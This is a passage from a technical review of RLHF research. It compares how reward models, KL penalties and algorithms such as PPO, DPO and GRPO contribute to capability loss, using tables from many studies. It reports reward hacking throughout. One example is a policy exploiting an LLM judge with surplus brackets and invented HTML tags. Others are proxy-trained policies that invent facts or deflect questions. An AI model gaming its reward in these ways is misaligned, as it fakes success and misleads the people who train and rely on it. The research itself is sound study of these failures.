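|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% | 9.2 | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% | 11.6 | 114.0 |

Switching to the pessimistic reward model raises the win rate by 33.6 points without the penalty but lowers it by 4.2 points with it. Experimenters who each ran a different half of this table could confidently reach opposite conclusions about which reward model is better. When each reward model gets the setting that suits it, the difference almost disappears (40.2% against 40.8%).

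The win rates come from a language model that compared each summary with a human one, so the true reward is unknown. Xu and colleagues also tested a task with a known reward, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the same model labelled the training data and graded the results. PPO scored 91.8 with the ordinary reward model and a KL penalty, and 98.3 with the pessimistic model and no penalty. Drift does not necessarily make a policy worse, since the unpenalized policy on TL;DR did well at a KL of 114.

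*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* keeps the reward model fixed and changes only the optimizer. Its reference resets, which update the KL reference during training, raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, as judged by a gold model. No fixed KL coefficient did as well. In these runs, the optimizer moved the policy onto a better curve, whereas the KL penalty in the OpenAI experiments only changed where on the curve the policy stopped. Resets did not help a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which won 82.5% without them and 82.0% with them.

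The proposed explanation is that reward models often make their worst mistakes at sharp peaks, where a small change to an answer causes a large change in its score. Resets seem to lead the policy to flatter regions. Gradient regularization is meant to do this directly, by penalizing updates in proportion to how steeply the reward changes with the policy's weights. The supporting proof assumes that answers vary continuously, but text is discrete, and the method does not protect against mistakes that cover a broad, flat region.

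### When the gold score is a capability

The same paper on gradient regularization also uses GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, which comes closer to measuring capability cost than win rates for summaries do. The paper compares two rewards for correctness, a rule that checks the final answer and a score from 1 to 5 from a small language model that is given the correct answer. The policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, got 37.5% of the test problems right before training.

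| Optimizer setting | Accuracy with rule | Accuracy with judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no regularization | 72.9% | 1.9% | 71.0 points |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 72.4% | 55.5% | 16.9 points |
| GRPO, gradient regularization | 75.7% | 67.8% | 7.9 points |

The last column shows the loss from replacing a trusted reward with a faulty one while keeping the optimizer the same, which ranges from 8 to 71 points. Without regularization, the policy learned to exploit the judge with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags, and lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. The judge was just as exploitable in the other two runs, but those policies ended up more accurate than they began.

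A smaller policy, trained three times in each setting, gave the same ordering, with differences of 31.4, 20.0 and 15.2 points. So the size of the reward's contribution depends heavily on the optimizer. The evidence is limited to one task, which was also the training task, and to a judge given written instructions instead of being trained on human comparisons.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, also treat the correctness of the final answer as the gold score, but use reward models trained on comparisons. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with PPO against four of them:

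- Standard is an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model.
- GoalRM has extra training to separate the internal representations of good and bad solutions.
- InfoRM passes its representation through a bottleneck meant to discard whatever is irrelevant to preferences.
- CausalRM, the paper's own method, splits the representation in two and computes the reward from one part. Further training removes information about the reward from the other part, which is meant to hold features such as length.

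The first column of results below gives the share of mathematics comparisons in which the reward model scored the correct answer higher. The other columns give the policy's accuracy on GSM8K, on the harder MATH benchmark, and averaged over five benchmarks from outside the training data.

| Reward model | Comparisons | GSM8K | MATH | Five others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting policy) | – | 80.4% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
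| Standard | 67.9% | 85.5% | 50.1% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 89.4% | 55.6% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 71.0% | 24.9% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 91.8% | 56.1% | 89.6% |

Here over-optimization is itself a capability loss. Training against InfoRM lowered the policy's accuracy on MATH by 28.4 points, and the reward model's scores diverged from accuracy as accuracy fell. Training against CausalRM with the same optimizer gave a small gain, so the reward model must account for much of the difference.

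The accuracies in the first column would not have predicted the policies' performance on MATH. InfoRM was only 1.8 points less accurate than Standard at judging comparisons, yet its policy scored 25.2 points lower on MATH. Standard was the most accurate of the four on MATH comparisons, but its policy still lost 3.2 points on that benchmark. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization. These results are evidence against extending that finding to reward models of different designs.

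Yang and colleagues found that the other three reward models tended to give lower scores to longer solutions, while CausalRM's scores hardly varied with length. A policy that learns to write less may leave out reasoning steps it needs, which could explain some of the damage. Differences in training strength could also explain some of it, since using the same PPO recipe doesn't ensure that the four runs reach the same KL.

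*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a large loss in legal reasoning under GRPO. Of 320 test questions, 141 went from right to wrong after training, and only 4 went from wrong to right. The policy's answers became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. Early in training, between steps 15 and 45 of 476, accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% to 33% while the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088.

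The logged KL at step 45 was about 0.007, which seems to contradict the rule of thumb that a small divergence means a model has kept its capabilities. But if that figure is per token, as is often the case in GRPO software, the KL for a whole answer could be hundreds of times larger. The experiment used one reward and one optimizer, so it can't separate their contributions to the capability loss.

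### When the gold model is wrong

Most gold scores are less trustworthy than a check on a mathematics answer, because in most of these experiments the gold score comes from another reward model, which has faults of its own. Gao and colleagues show the answers that best-of-N selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the proxy selected "A sponge", which has a gold reward of 0.48. With 30,000 samples, it selected a sentence about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55. The gold reward was higher for the second answer, although most people would say that the sponge was right.

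The design measures only how far the proxy departs from the gold model. Gao and colleagues say its main limitation is that it leaves out any difference between the labels and what people actually want. They also point out that real reward models may have correlated errors. If the gold model and the proxy both overvalue long answers, a policy that pads its answers will appear to improve on both.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a gold reward can miss. The study used two gold models and two proxies with matched accuracy. Between 41% and 66% of the rise in proxy reward had no counterpart in true quality as the gold models measured it. The gold reward levelled off, which suggests wasted training more than harm and would not lead anyone to expect the failures that the proxies taught. Policies trained on a proxy that favoured confident details invented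 facts about nonexistent things in 97% to 100% of tests. Policies trained on the other proxy, which favoured displays of diligence, deflected 67% to 98% of factual questions.

Researchers also can't use a gold model to measure how much of a capability loss comes from the reward model unless they train a policy directly on the gold reward. Gao and colleagues optimized only against proxies. A policy trained on their gold reward might also have lost reading comprehension or arithmetic ability, which only a separate capability benchmark would have revealed.

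## Tülu 2: changing the data, algorithm and reward model one at a time

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) changed the preference data, the algorithm, the reward model and PPO's training prompts in turn, and scored the resulting policies on capability benchmarks.

The main runs all started from the 13-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2, an open chat model, after SFT but before preference training. Eleven benchmarks measured the results in six groups: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The overall score is the average of the six group scores, and the starting model scored 56.8.

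They began by running DPO on 14 preference datasets. The best was UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated answers separately on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Training on it raised the overall score to 61.0. The quality of the preference judgments mattered more than the quality of the answers being judged.

Some datasets reduced coding ability. Training on about 61,000 comparisons from the question-and-answer site StackExchange lowered the coding score from 45.1 to 42.4, and training on 500,000 lowered it to 39.6.

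### The same comparisons under DPO and PPO

For five of the datasets, Ivison and colleagues trained one policy with DPO and another with PPO. PPO used a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same comparisons. They cut the larger datasets to about 61,000 comparisons each. The overall score below also includes factual knowledge and instruction following.

| Preference data | Algorithm | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Overall |
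|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | – | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 91.8 | 56.8 |
| StackExchange | DPO | 47.8 | 42.4 | 56.2 | 92.0 | 56.7 |
| StackExchange | PPO | 47.8 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 92.6 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | DPO | 50.2 | 45.9 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | PPO | 49.2 | 46.4 | 55.8 | 79.4 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | DPO | 47.6 | 44.2 | 60.0 | 93.4 | 57.8 |
| HH-RLHF | PPO | 48.6 | 45.9 | 58.0 | 92.8 | 57.9 |
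| Nectar | DPO | 45.8 | 39.0 | 68.1 | 93.3 | 58.4 |
| Nectar | PPO | 51.2 | 45.6 | 60.1 | 92.6 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | DPO | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback | PPO | 52.0 | 47.7 | 71.5 | 91.8 | 62.2 |

On Nectar, a set of chatbot answers ranked by GPT-4, DPO lowered the coding score by 6.1 points, while PPO raised it by half a point. Both runs used the same comparisons, so the loss depended on the algorithm.

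Chatbot Arena was the only dataset in the table that lowered safety under either algorithm, by 24.5 points under DPO and 12.4 under PPO. The data caused the loss, and the algorithm changed its size. A likely reason is that Chatbot Arena's comparisons come from visitors who vote between two anonymous chatbots, and visitors who make risky requests may well prefer the chatbot that complies. If so, even a reward model that learned those votes perfectly would lower the safety score.

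PPO may look gentler than DPO in the table partly because it moved the policy less, as the runs were not matched on KL. The averages over the five datasets roughly fit this explanation, with PPO scoring 2.9 points higher than DPO on coding and 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. On Nectar, DPO raised truthfulness by 11.5 points, against 3.5 for PPO. But how far the policy moved can't be the whole explanation, because reasoning on Nectar rose under PPO and fell under DPO, and on UltraFeedback PPO had the larger gain in truthfulness too.

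The difference in overall score averages only 0.7 points, and some of the individual differences could easily be chance. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 20 variants of DPO, five times each, and tested it on GSM8K. The five runs of ordinary DPO had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. No variant was significantly better than ordinary DPO after correcting for the number of comparisons. This is only limited evidence that the variants perform equally, because even a variant with a 4.1-point lead failed the test.

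Model size can also change how algorithms rank. In Li's experiments, SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, was the worst of five offline methods on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters (38.7%) and the best at 7 billion (85.8%). Part of the reversal came from formatting, since SimPO's answers at the larger size fitted the strict scoring rule unusually well. The ranking of PPO and DPO on Tülu 2 may therefore not hold for a different model.

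### What "algorithm" includes

Replacing PPO with DPO changes the update rule, removes the separate reward model, and trains on stored answers instead of newly generated ones. It also replaces the KL penalty on the policy's own answers with a β that acts only through the probabilities of the stored answers. The 6.6-point difference in coding on Nectar could have come from any of these changes.

DPO's implicit reward is a function of the policy's own probabilities, so experimenters can't replace it without also changing the optimizer. They can instead relabel the stored pairs with a trusted score and train again.

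DPO's implicit reward may also be worse than a separate reward model trained on the same comparisons. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides the gap between DPO and training with a separate reward model into a part due to what the reward model and the policy can represent and a part due to limited data. When neither the reward model nor the policy can represent the truth exactly, either approach can do better, depending on what each gets wrong. The paper also constructs a case where the true reward is sparse and a separate reward model needs far fewer comparisons than DPO. Some of the difference that an experimenter would attribute to the algorithm may therefore come from how well each method learns the reward.

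DPO's control over drift is also weaker than the β in its formula suggests. The loss depends only on how the odds between the two stored answers change. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, point out that multiplying both answers' probabilities by the same number leaves the loss unchanged. In this made-up example, policies A and B have exactly the same DPO loss, because each doubles the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one:

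| Policy | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0 |
| A | 60% | 15% | 25% | 0.08 |
| B | 4% | 1% | 95% | 0.70 |

(The KL figures are calculated with all the other answers grouped as one.) Policy B has almost stopped giving either answer that the annotators saw, and nothing in the comparison limits what it gives instead. A KL penalty on sampled answers would favor policy A. The loss allows solutions like policy B, although in practice many of them are ruled out because the same network produces all the answers.

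*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives a more extreme example. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the only data are two annotators' opposite preferences between the first two. A policy that always gives the third answer, which neither annotator judged, minimizes the DPO loss. When the researchers trained a small network on a single comparison, both answers in the comparison became less likely and probability moved to answers outside the data.

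This is one way DPO can over-optimize without a separate reward model to exploit. The same researchers found that DPO's win rates rise and fall much as PPO's gold reward does. They trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven values of β. Runs with loose constraints often did best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest. IPO, a variant whose loss aims for a fixed gap between the two answers, drifted and deteriorated less.

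They also found that, among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy at picking the preferred answer did not predict policy quality. Testing a DPO policy for how often its implicit reward picks the preferred answer is therefore not a way to measure the reward's share of the damage.

### DPO's losses in mathematics

Jiang and colleagues measured capability directly. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on mathematics problems, then trained it on the HH-RLHF comparisons, which are about helpful and harmless conversation. They compared DPO and IPO with their own method, MPO, which adds a term that keeps training the policy on the earlier SFT data.

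| Benchmark | After SFT | DPO | IPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64.8% | 58.9% | 58.5% | 67.1% |
| MATH | 17.0% | 12.9% | 12.2% | 16.0% |

DPO lowered scores by 5.9 points on GSM8K and 4.1 on MATH. DPO uses no separate reward model, so an exploited reward model can't explain the drop. MPO learned from the same comparisons and improved on GSM8K, so most of the loss wasn't an unavoidable result of the preference data either. MPO's scores on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, were almost as high as DPO's.

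MPO kept training the model on mathematics during preference training, so its success doesn't show that DPO's way of using preferences was at fault. The cause is as unclear as it is for OpenAI's PPO-ptx. The researchers warn that this continued training may overfit the old data.

Another pair of results from the same paper shows that the effect of DPO depends on the starting model. The HellaSwag score rose from 77.3% to 82.0% under DPO when SFT had used the preferred HH-RLHF answers, but fell from 84.1% to 80.1% when SFT had included HellaSwag's own training questions. DPO used the same public comparisons in both cases, and the final scores were within two points of each other. The score fell in the second case mainly because that model started higher.

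### Fresh answers or stored answers

Several later experiments test the differences between PPO and DPO separately. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the IPO loss with the same hyperparameters for offline and online training. In the offline version, the policy learned from stored pairs. In the online version, the policy generated new pairs during training, and a preference model trained on the stored pairs chose the winners.

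On all four datasets, the online policies generally won more comparisons at the same KL, as judged by a gold preference model. They also reached higher peak win rates. If anything, the comparison favored the offline method, because the researchers pooled its results over many settings and did little tuning of the online one.

The offline policies were better than the online ones at picking the preferred answer from a pair, but worse at writing good answers. The researchers did not find that the wider variety of online answers, or the quality of the stored ones, explained the gap. Storing answers close to those the starting policy would have given did help.

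*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) suggests that offline methods deteriorate more because they regularize the policy using stored answers alone. This fits the example of policies A and B, but it is a hypothesis. The online runs also used a separate preference model, so the source of the answers was not quite the only difference.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, removed that difference by using an exact reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems and used a program to check the final answers in every run. They varied how often the model generating the training answers received the policy's latest weights.

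The starting model solved 47.4% of MATH500, a test set of 500 math problems. Offline DPO, which trained only on the starting model's answers, raised this to 53.7%. When the answers instead came from a copy of the model refreshed every 100 updates, every 10 updates or every update, DPO scored 58.9%, 57.2% and 58.7%, respectively. GRPO, which always used fresh answers, reached 58.1%. The standard errors are 1.1 to 1.6 points, so the last four scores are indistinguishable, but all are higher than offline DPO's.

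How recently the answers were generated made a difference of about 5 points, while replacing the DPO loss with GRPO's made almost none. These are gains in mathematics rather than losses, but they suggest that much of the difference between "PPO" and "DPO" may come from DPO's use of stored answers.

This also helps explain why rankings conflict. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 runs on a 2-billion-parameter model. DPO was among the best and PPO was not, the opposite of the Tülu 2 result. But the DPO it tested used new preferences collected during training, which makes it a different procedure from the one in Tülu 2. The study measured reward, overlap with reference summaries, and win rates from a judge that was right about 70% of the time, so an algorithm could rank first and still make the model much less capable.

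### A better reward model under the same PPO

Ivison and colleagues also varied the reward model while keeping PPO as the algorithm. They used four reward models, training one with 13 billion parameters and one with 70 billion on UltraFeedback, and another of each size on a mixture of datasets. With the UltraFeedback models, the gain from best-of-N was 5.8 points at the smaller size and 10.3 at the larger. The overall score after PPO differed much less, at 62.2 with the smaller model and 62.8 with the larger.

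Most of that small improvement came from GSM8K, which rose by about 5 points. GSM8K is one of two reasoning benchmarks, and reasoning is one of six groups, so a 5-point rise adds 5/12, or about 0.4 points, to the overall score. The other benchmarks together added about 0.2 points.

The reward model evidently became much better at choosing among the starting model's answers, but this improved benchmark scores after PPO only slightly. That doesn't show that reward models contribute little to capability costs, because PPO with the 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model had already matched or beaten the starting model in all six groups, leaving no group-level loss for a better reward model to prevent. The same comparison on the Chatbot Arena data, where PPO lowered the safety score by 12.4 points, would have been more informative.

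Both reward models were also learned, so this comparison can't replace one that uses a trusted reward. If GPT-4's ratings favored something that harms a capability, the larger reward model could have learned that bias more accurately.

According to the paper's appendices, the effect of the KL coefficient depends on the reward model. The ranking of two reward models may therefore change with the coefficient, as it did in the experiments by Xu and colleagues on pessimistic reward models. Scores on some benchmarks fall when PPO runs for longer, so the result also depends on when training stops.

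### Prompts as a hidden cause

PPO can train on any prompt because the reward model scores whatever the policy answers, whereas DPO needs a stored preference pair for each prompt. PPO therefore adds a decision about which prompts to use, and this decision can easily get little attention in papers.

Ivison and colleagues found that, of the four parts they changed, extra prompts mattered least on average. But in one set of runs on Llama 3, changing only the PPO prompts lowered the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6. That drop is far larger than any gap between the DPO and PPO reasoning scores in the table above. The reasoning score averages two benchmarks, so their combined drop was about 40 points.

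As with the reading scores on OpenLLaMA, part of the drop may come from how the policy presents its answers. Either way, both runs used the same reward model and algorithm. An experimenter who had changed the reward model and the prompts together might have attributed all 20 points to the reward model.

Lanchantin and colleagues made one such joint change. Alongside their mathematics runs, they trained the same Llama model with online DPO on requests people had sent to ChatGPT, using a learned reward model to score the responses. The results below also include AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality in which GPT-4o compares answers, with a correction that removes the advantage of longer ones.

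| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting model) | – | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Mathematics | answer checker | 58.7% | 36.2% |
| Chat | learned reward model | 35.0% | 62.8% |
| Both | each on its own prompts | 57.3% | 65.6% |

Training on chat lowered the mathematics score by 12.4 points. The learned reward model may have contributed, since its preference for long answers made the policy's answers grow during training. But the two single-task runs differ in both reward and prompts, so they don't show how much of the 23.7-point gap between them comes from each. Separating the two effects would take a further run, on mathematics prompts scored by the learned reward model.

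The policy in the last row, trained on both kinds of prompt, still learned from the same chat reward model. It scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval than the policy trained on chat alone, and well above the starting model on mathematics. Training on mathematics problems with an exact reward therefore more than offset any harm from the chat reward. The order of training also mattered. Training on mathematics and then chat gave a MATH500 score of 33.3%, while the reverse order gave 54.7%.

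Training on a narrow set of prompts doesn't always damage other abilities. Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K problems with SFT, four offline preference methods and a version of GRPO. The resulting GSM8K scores spanned 19.3 points. Every method's average on three general benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande) stayed within 0.3 points of the starting model's 59.3%.

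The training was short, and all three benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, which could miss a loss in written answers. A study using only these benchmarks would have found no capability loss and no difference between the algorithms.

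## Seventeen reward models under one PPO recipe

The Tülu 2 experiments ran PPO with only four reward models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) ran it with 17, starting from a later Tülu model, and scored the resulting policies on capability benchmarks.

RewardBench 2 itself tests reward models without training a policy. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unpublished questions that people asked chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is right, and gets a point if the right answer scores highest, so random guessing would score 25%.

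Five of the six domains work this way. They cover factual errors, mathematics, safety, precise instructions (such as "Answer without the letter u") and whether an answer addresses the question. The sixth, Ties, uses questions with many right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well on Ties if it scores every right answer above every wrong one and gives the right answers similar scores. The overall score is the average of the six domains.

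The best reward model in the original paper scored 84.1. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has since reached 85.1 without training a reward model. A general-purpose language model graded each answer, partly against a checklist written for the prompt, and code checked exact requirements such as length.

### Choosing among 16 answers

Malik and colleagues first used 113 reward models for best-of-N sampling. They generated 16 answers to each question with Tülu 3 8B SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that had not yet had preference training. The questions came from seven benchmarks of mathematics, coding, factual recall, reasoning, instruction following and chat. For each question, they graded the answer that each reward model scored highest.

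The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 and on this task correlated at 0.87, so one explains about three-quarters of the variation in the other. Using a fairly weak model to write the answers helped, because stronger models got so many right that the reward models had few wrong answers to reject.

Best-of-N is useful for finding the cause of a capability loss because the policy's weights never change. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and we sample 16 answers. Picking one at random gives 60% accuracy. A reward model that ranks a right answer first whenever there is one would raise accuracy to almost 100%, while one that does the same for wrong answers would lower it to almost zero, because all 16 answers are right only 0.03% of the time.

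Selection can therefore greatly lower a benchmark score even though the model has lost no capability, and picking at random restores the original score. If best-of-N scores worse than random picking, the loss must come from how the reward model ranks the samples, because best-of-N doesn't update the weights. This test doesn't show whether the reward model learned its annotators' preferences correctly.

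### The PPO runs

For the second test, Malik and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B SFT with PPO against each of 17 reward models. They used prompts from the Tülu 3 preference data and a KL coefficient of 0.05. They averaged the results over nine tasks. The starting model scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the Tülu preference data scored 60.3.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
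|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tülu 3 family, trained at least partly on Tülu comparisons | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Two from the Tülu 3 family, trained only on other comparisons | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Flipped preferences, A | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Flipped preferences, B | 22.1 | 39.7 | 54.2 |
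| Flipped preferences, C | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

(The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so the difference between them has no meaning.)

The nine reward models in the first row differ by almost 19 points on RewardBench 2, but their policies differ by only 1.2 points. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5, the second lowest of the nine. Even the 1.2 points may be mostly noise, since two of these reward models had the same base model, training data, learning rate and number of passes over the data, yet their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3. As with the larger reward model in the Tülu 2 experiments, better reward models helped much less under PPO than their other scores would suggest.

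To get some bad reward models, the researchers swapped preferred and rejected answers in the training comparisons. Of the 17 policies, only the one trained against reward model C ended below the starting model, with a capability cost of 16.1 points. C scored far below chance on RewardBench 2, so it had learned to favor wrong answers. Best-of-16 selection also gave much worse answers with C than with B, which scored close to chance on the benchmark. C's reward is enough to explain a bad policy, although PPO may have added some forgetting.

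The policy trained against B did not get worse, which is more surprising. But the scores after PPO come from the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training) across several hyperparameter settings. The table therefore gives the peak of a run that improved and then collapsed, and an early checkpoint of a run that only got worse, which may be almost as good as the starting model. B's 54.2 could come from a policy that nearly random rewards did not harm, or from an early checkpoint of a run that later deteriorated.

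Choosing the best checkpoint also raises scores by chance. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the highest score will be about 0.8 points too high on average. Choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint is a reasonable way to pick a model for release, but it hides capability losses.

The nine-task average may also hide losses on single tasks. Because of problems with extracting answers, it leaves out DROP, one of the reading tests on which InstructGPT and OpenLLaMA got worse.

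### Reward models from another family

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest RewardBench 2 scores of the 17 and gave the best results in best-of-16 sampling, but the policies trained with them using PPO barely improved on the starting model.

Three of the 17 runs isolate the effect of the reward model's base model. Their reward models had the same training data, learning rate and number of passes, but one was built on Tülu 3 8B SFT and two on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The policy trained with the Tülu-based reward model scored 60.4, while those trained with the Llama-based ones scored 54.5 and 55.8, which is 4.6 to 5.9 points lower. All three policies finished above 54.1, so the lower scores are smaller gains rather than capability costs.

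Both families started from Llama 3.1 8B Base and differ only in their later training, so a mismatch can occur even when the architecture and pretraining data are the same.

Training the reward model on different comparisons had a smaller effect. Two Tülu-based reward models were trained only on the Skywork collection, and the policies trained with them scored 57.0 and 58.5. Malik and colleagues attribute this to the difference between Skywork's prompts and the prompts used in PPO. But the Tülu comparisons also include answers written by Tülu 3 SFT itself. The Skywork reward models therefore had less training on answers like the policy's as well as on prompts like those in PPO, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

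The five mismatched reward models produced worse policies than the matched ones, which scores on other reward model benchmarks would not have predicted. On the original RewardBench, all five scored higher than all nine matched models.

A possible explanation comes from a separate test in the same paper. Reward models ranked answers from eight language models to 977 prompts, and they ranked answers from their own model family slightly higher than other reward models did. Under best-of-16, every candidate came from Tülu, so this bias could have little effect on which one was chosen. Under PPO, the policy could change its style to suit a Llama-based reward model, and some of that change may not have made its answers more accurate.

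Differences in reward scale could also explain the gap. The researchers still found the gap when they repeated the mismatched runs with a KL coefficient of 0.0325, but for the ideal policy, that change is equivalent to multiplying every reward by only 1.54. If the Llama-based reward models gave scores a third as far apart as the Tülu-based ones did, the KL penalty would have constrained PPO too tightly at both settings. Even an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly if its scores for that policy's answers hardly vary.

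### Why a reward model can pass best-of-N and fail under PPO

Best-of-16 can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as it was under the starting model, because an answer with probability p has at most a 16p chance of appearing among 16 samples. An answer that the starting model gives once in a million tries would appear no more than 16 times in a million. PPO has no such limit, and enough updates could make that answer the policy's usual one. Ackermann and colleagues showed that reward models can misjudge unfamiliar answers, and best-of-16 would almost never reveal a mistake about an answer this rare.

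*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) limits this worry. It proves that, in a simplified model of training with a single prompt and exact gradients, wrong rewards have almost no effect on the policy if they apply only to answers that are rare enough at the start. The starting probability below which this holds shrinks exponentially with training time, so a mistake that is harmless in a short run may matter in a long one.

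Reward scale makes another difference. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so doubling them changes none of its picks, whereas PPO with a fixed KL coefficient may then move much further. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, give an example in which this could matter. They trained three ordinary kinds of reward model on comparisons that several annotators had judged:

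- BT, the Bradley-Terry model, learned the share of annotators who preferred each answer.
- BT(Hard) learned only which answer the majority preferred.
- Gaussian predicted both an average reward and a measure of uncertainty.

The reward models BT, BT(Hard) and Gaussian did about equally well under best-of-N, as scored by a larger gold reward model. When a 1-billion-parameter policy was trained against each with PPO, the gold reward soon fell with BT(Hard) and Gaussian but not with BT. BT had the lowest RewardBench accuracy of the three, at 71.7%, and BT(Hard) had the highest, at 75.9%.

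Fang and colleagues attribute the two failures to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the reward model's mistakes. The scale of the rewards may also have contributed. BT(Hard) gave larger reward gaps than BT, because BT shrinks the gap when annotators disagree. For Gaussian, the comparisons don't determine the scale, since multiplying the rewards and uncertainties by the same number leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Unless the PPO code rescaled the rewards, the penalty may have been effectively much stronger for some of the three policies than for others. The results also show a loss of estimated quality, not of a particular capability.

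Finally, best-of-N tests the reward model on the benchmark questions. PPO in the Tülu 3 experiments trained on other prompts, so any effect on GSM8K had to carry over from those. A reward model can score mathematics answers well and still reinforce habits on chat prompts that make the policy worse at mathematics.

A loss under best-of-N is therefore strong evidence that the reward is at fault. A loss that appears only under PPO does not identify the cause, since it may come from forgetting, an unstable optimizer, or reward errors that 16 samples were too few to find.

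### Accuracy and the policy it produces

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used gold rewards to test the link between reward model accuracy and policy quality. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model in turn served as the gold one, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs.

They also trained a policy on the gold reward itself, which Gao and colleagues had not done. This let them calculate how much of the possible improvement a proxy achieved:

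share of gain = (gold reward after training on the proxy − gold reward at the start) / (gold reward after training on the gold reward − gold reward at the start)

If training on the gold reward raises the gold score by 2 points and training on the proxy raises it by 1.2, the share is 0.6. Both runs use the same optimizer settings, so the remaining 0.4 is the effect of replacing the gold reward with the proxy. The same comparison defines the reward model's part in a capability cost, except that Wen and colleagues measured gold reward rather than benchmark scores.

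More accurate proxies generally gave better policies, but the link was weaker under PPO than under best-of-N. The rank correlation (1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different policies. All the reward models and the policy started from the same Llama model, so different base models can't explain the scatter. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, which probably let the proxies' mistakes affect the policies more.

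The difference was much larger for mathematics. A proxy's accuracy on mathematics comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.61 with its result on mathematics prompts under best-of-N, but only 0.15 under PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts affect one another during PPO because a single set of weights learns from all of them. A reward model's mathematics score may therefore be a poor predictor of how it will affect a policy's mathematics performance under PPO.

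How informative a reward model's accuracy is also depends on which answers the test compares. Accuracy was most informative under PPO when the test compared good answers with middling ones, and under best-of-N when it compared middling answers with poor ones. This fits the idea that PPO pushes the policy further than best-of-N does, so the reward model has to tell good answers from slightly better ones. Rewriting the test prompts also weakened the correlation under PPO. Taking the test answers from the policy's own starting model did not consistently improve predictions.

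A benchmark made for a specific use may not predict results after PPO much better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its rank correlation with results after PPO was 0.37, higher than that of the benchmarks it was compared with but still weak.

### Larger reward models and mathematics

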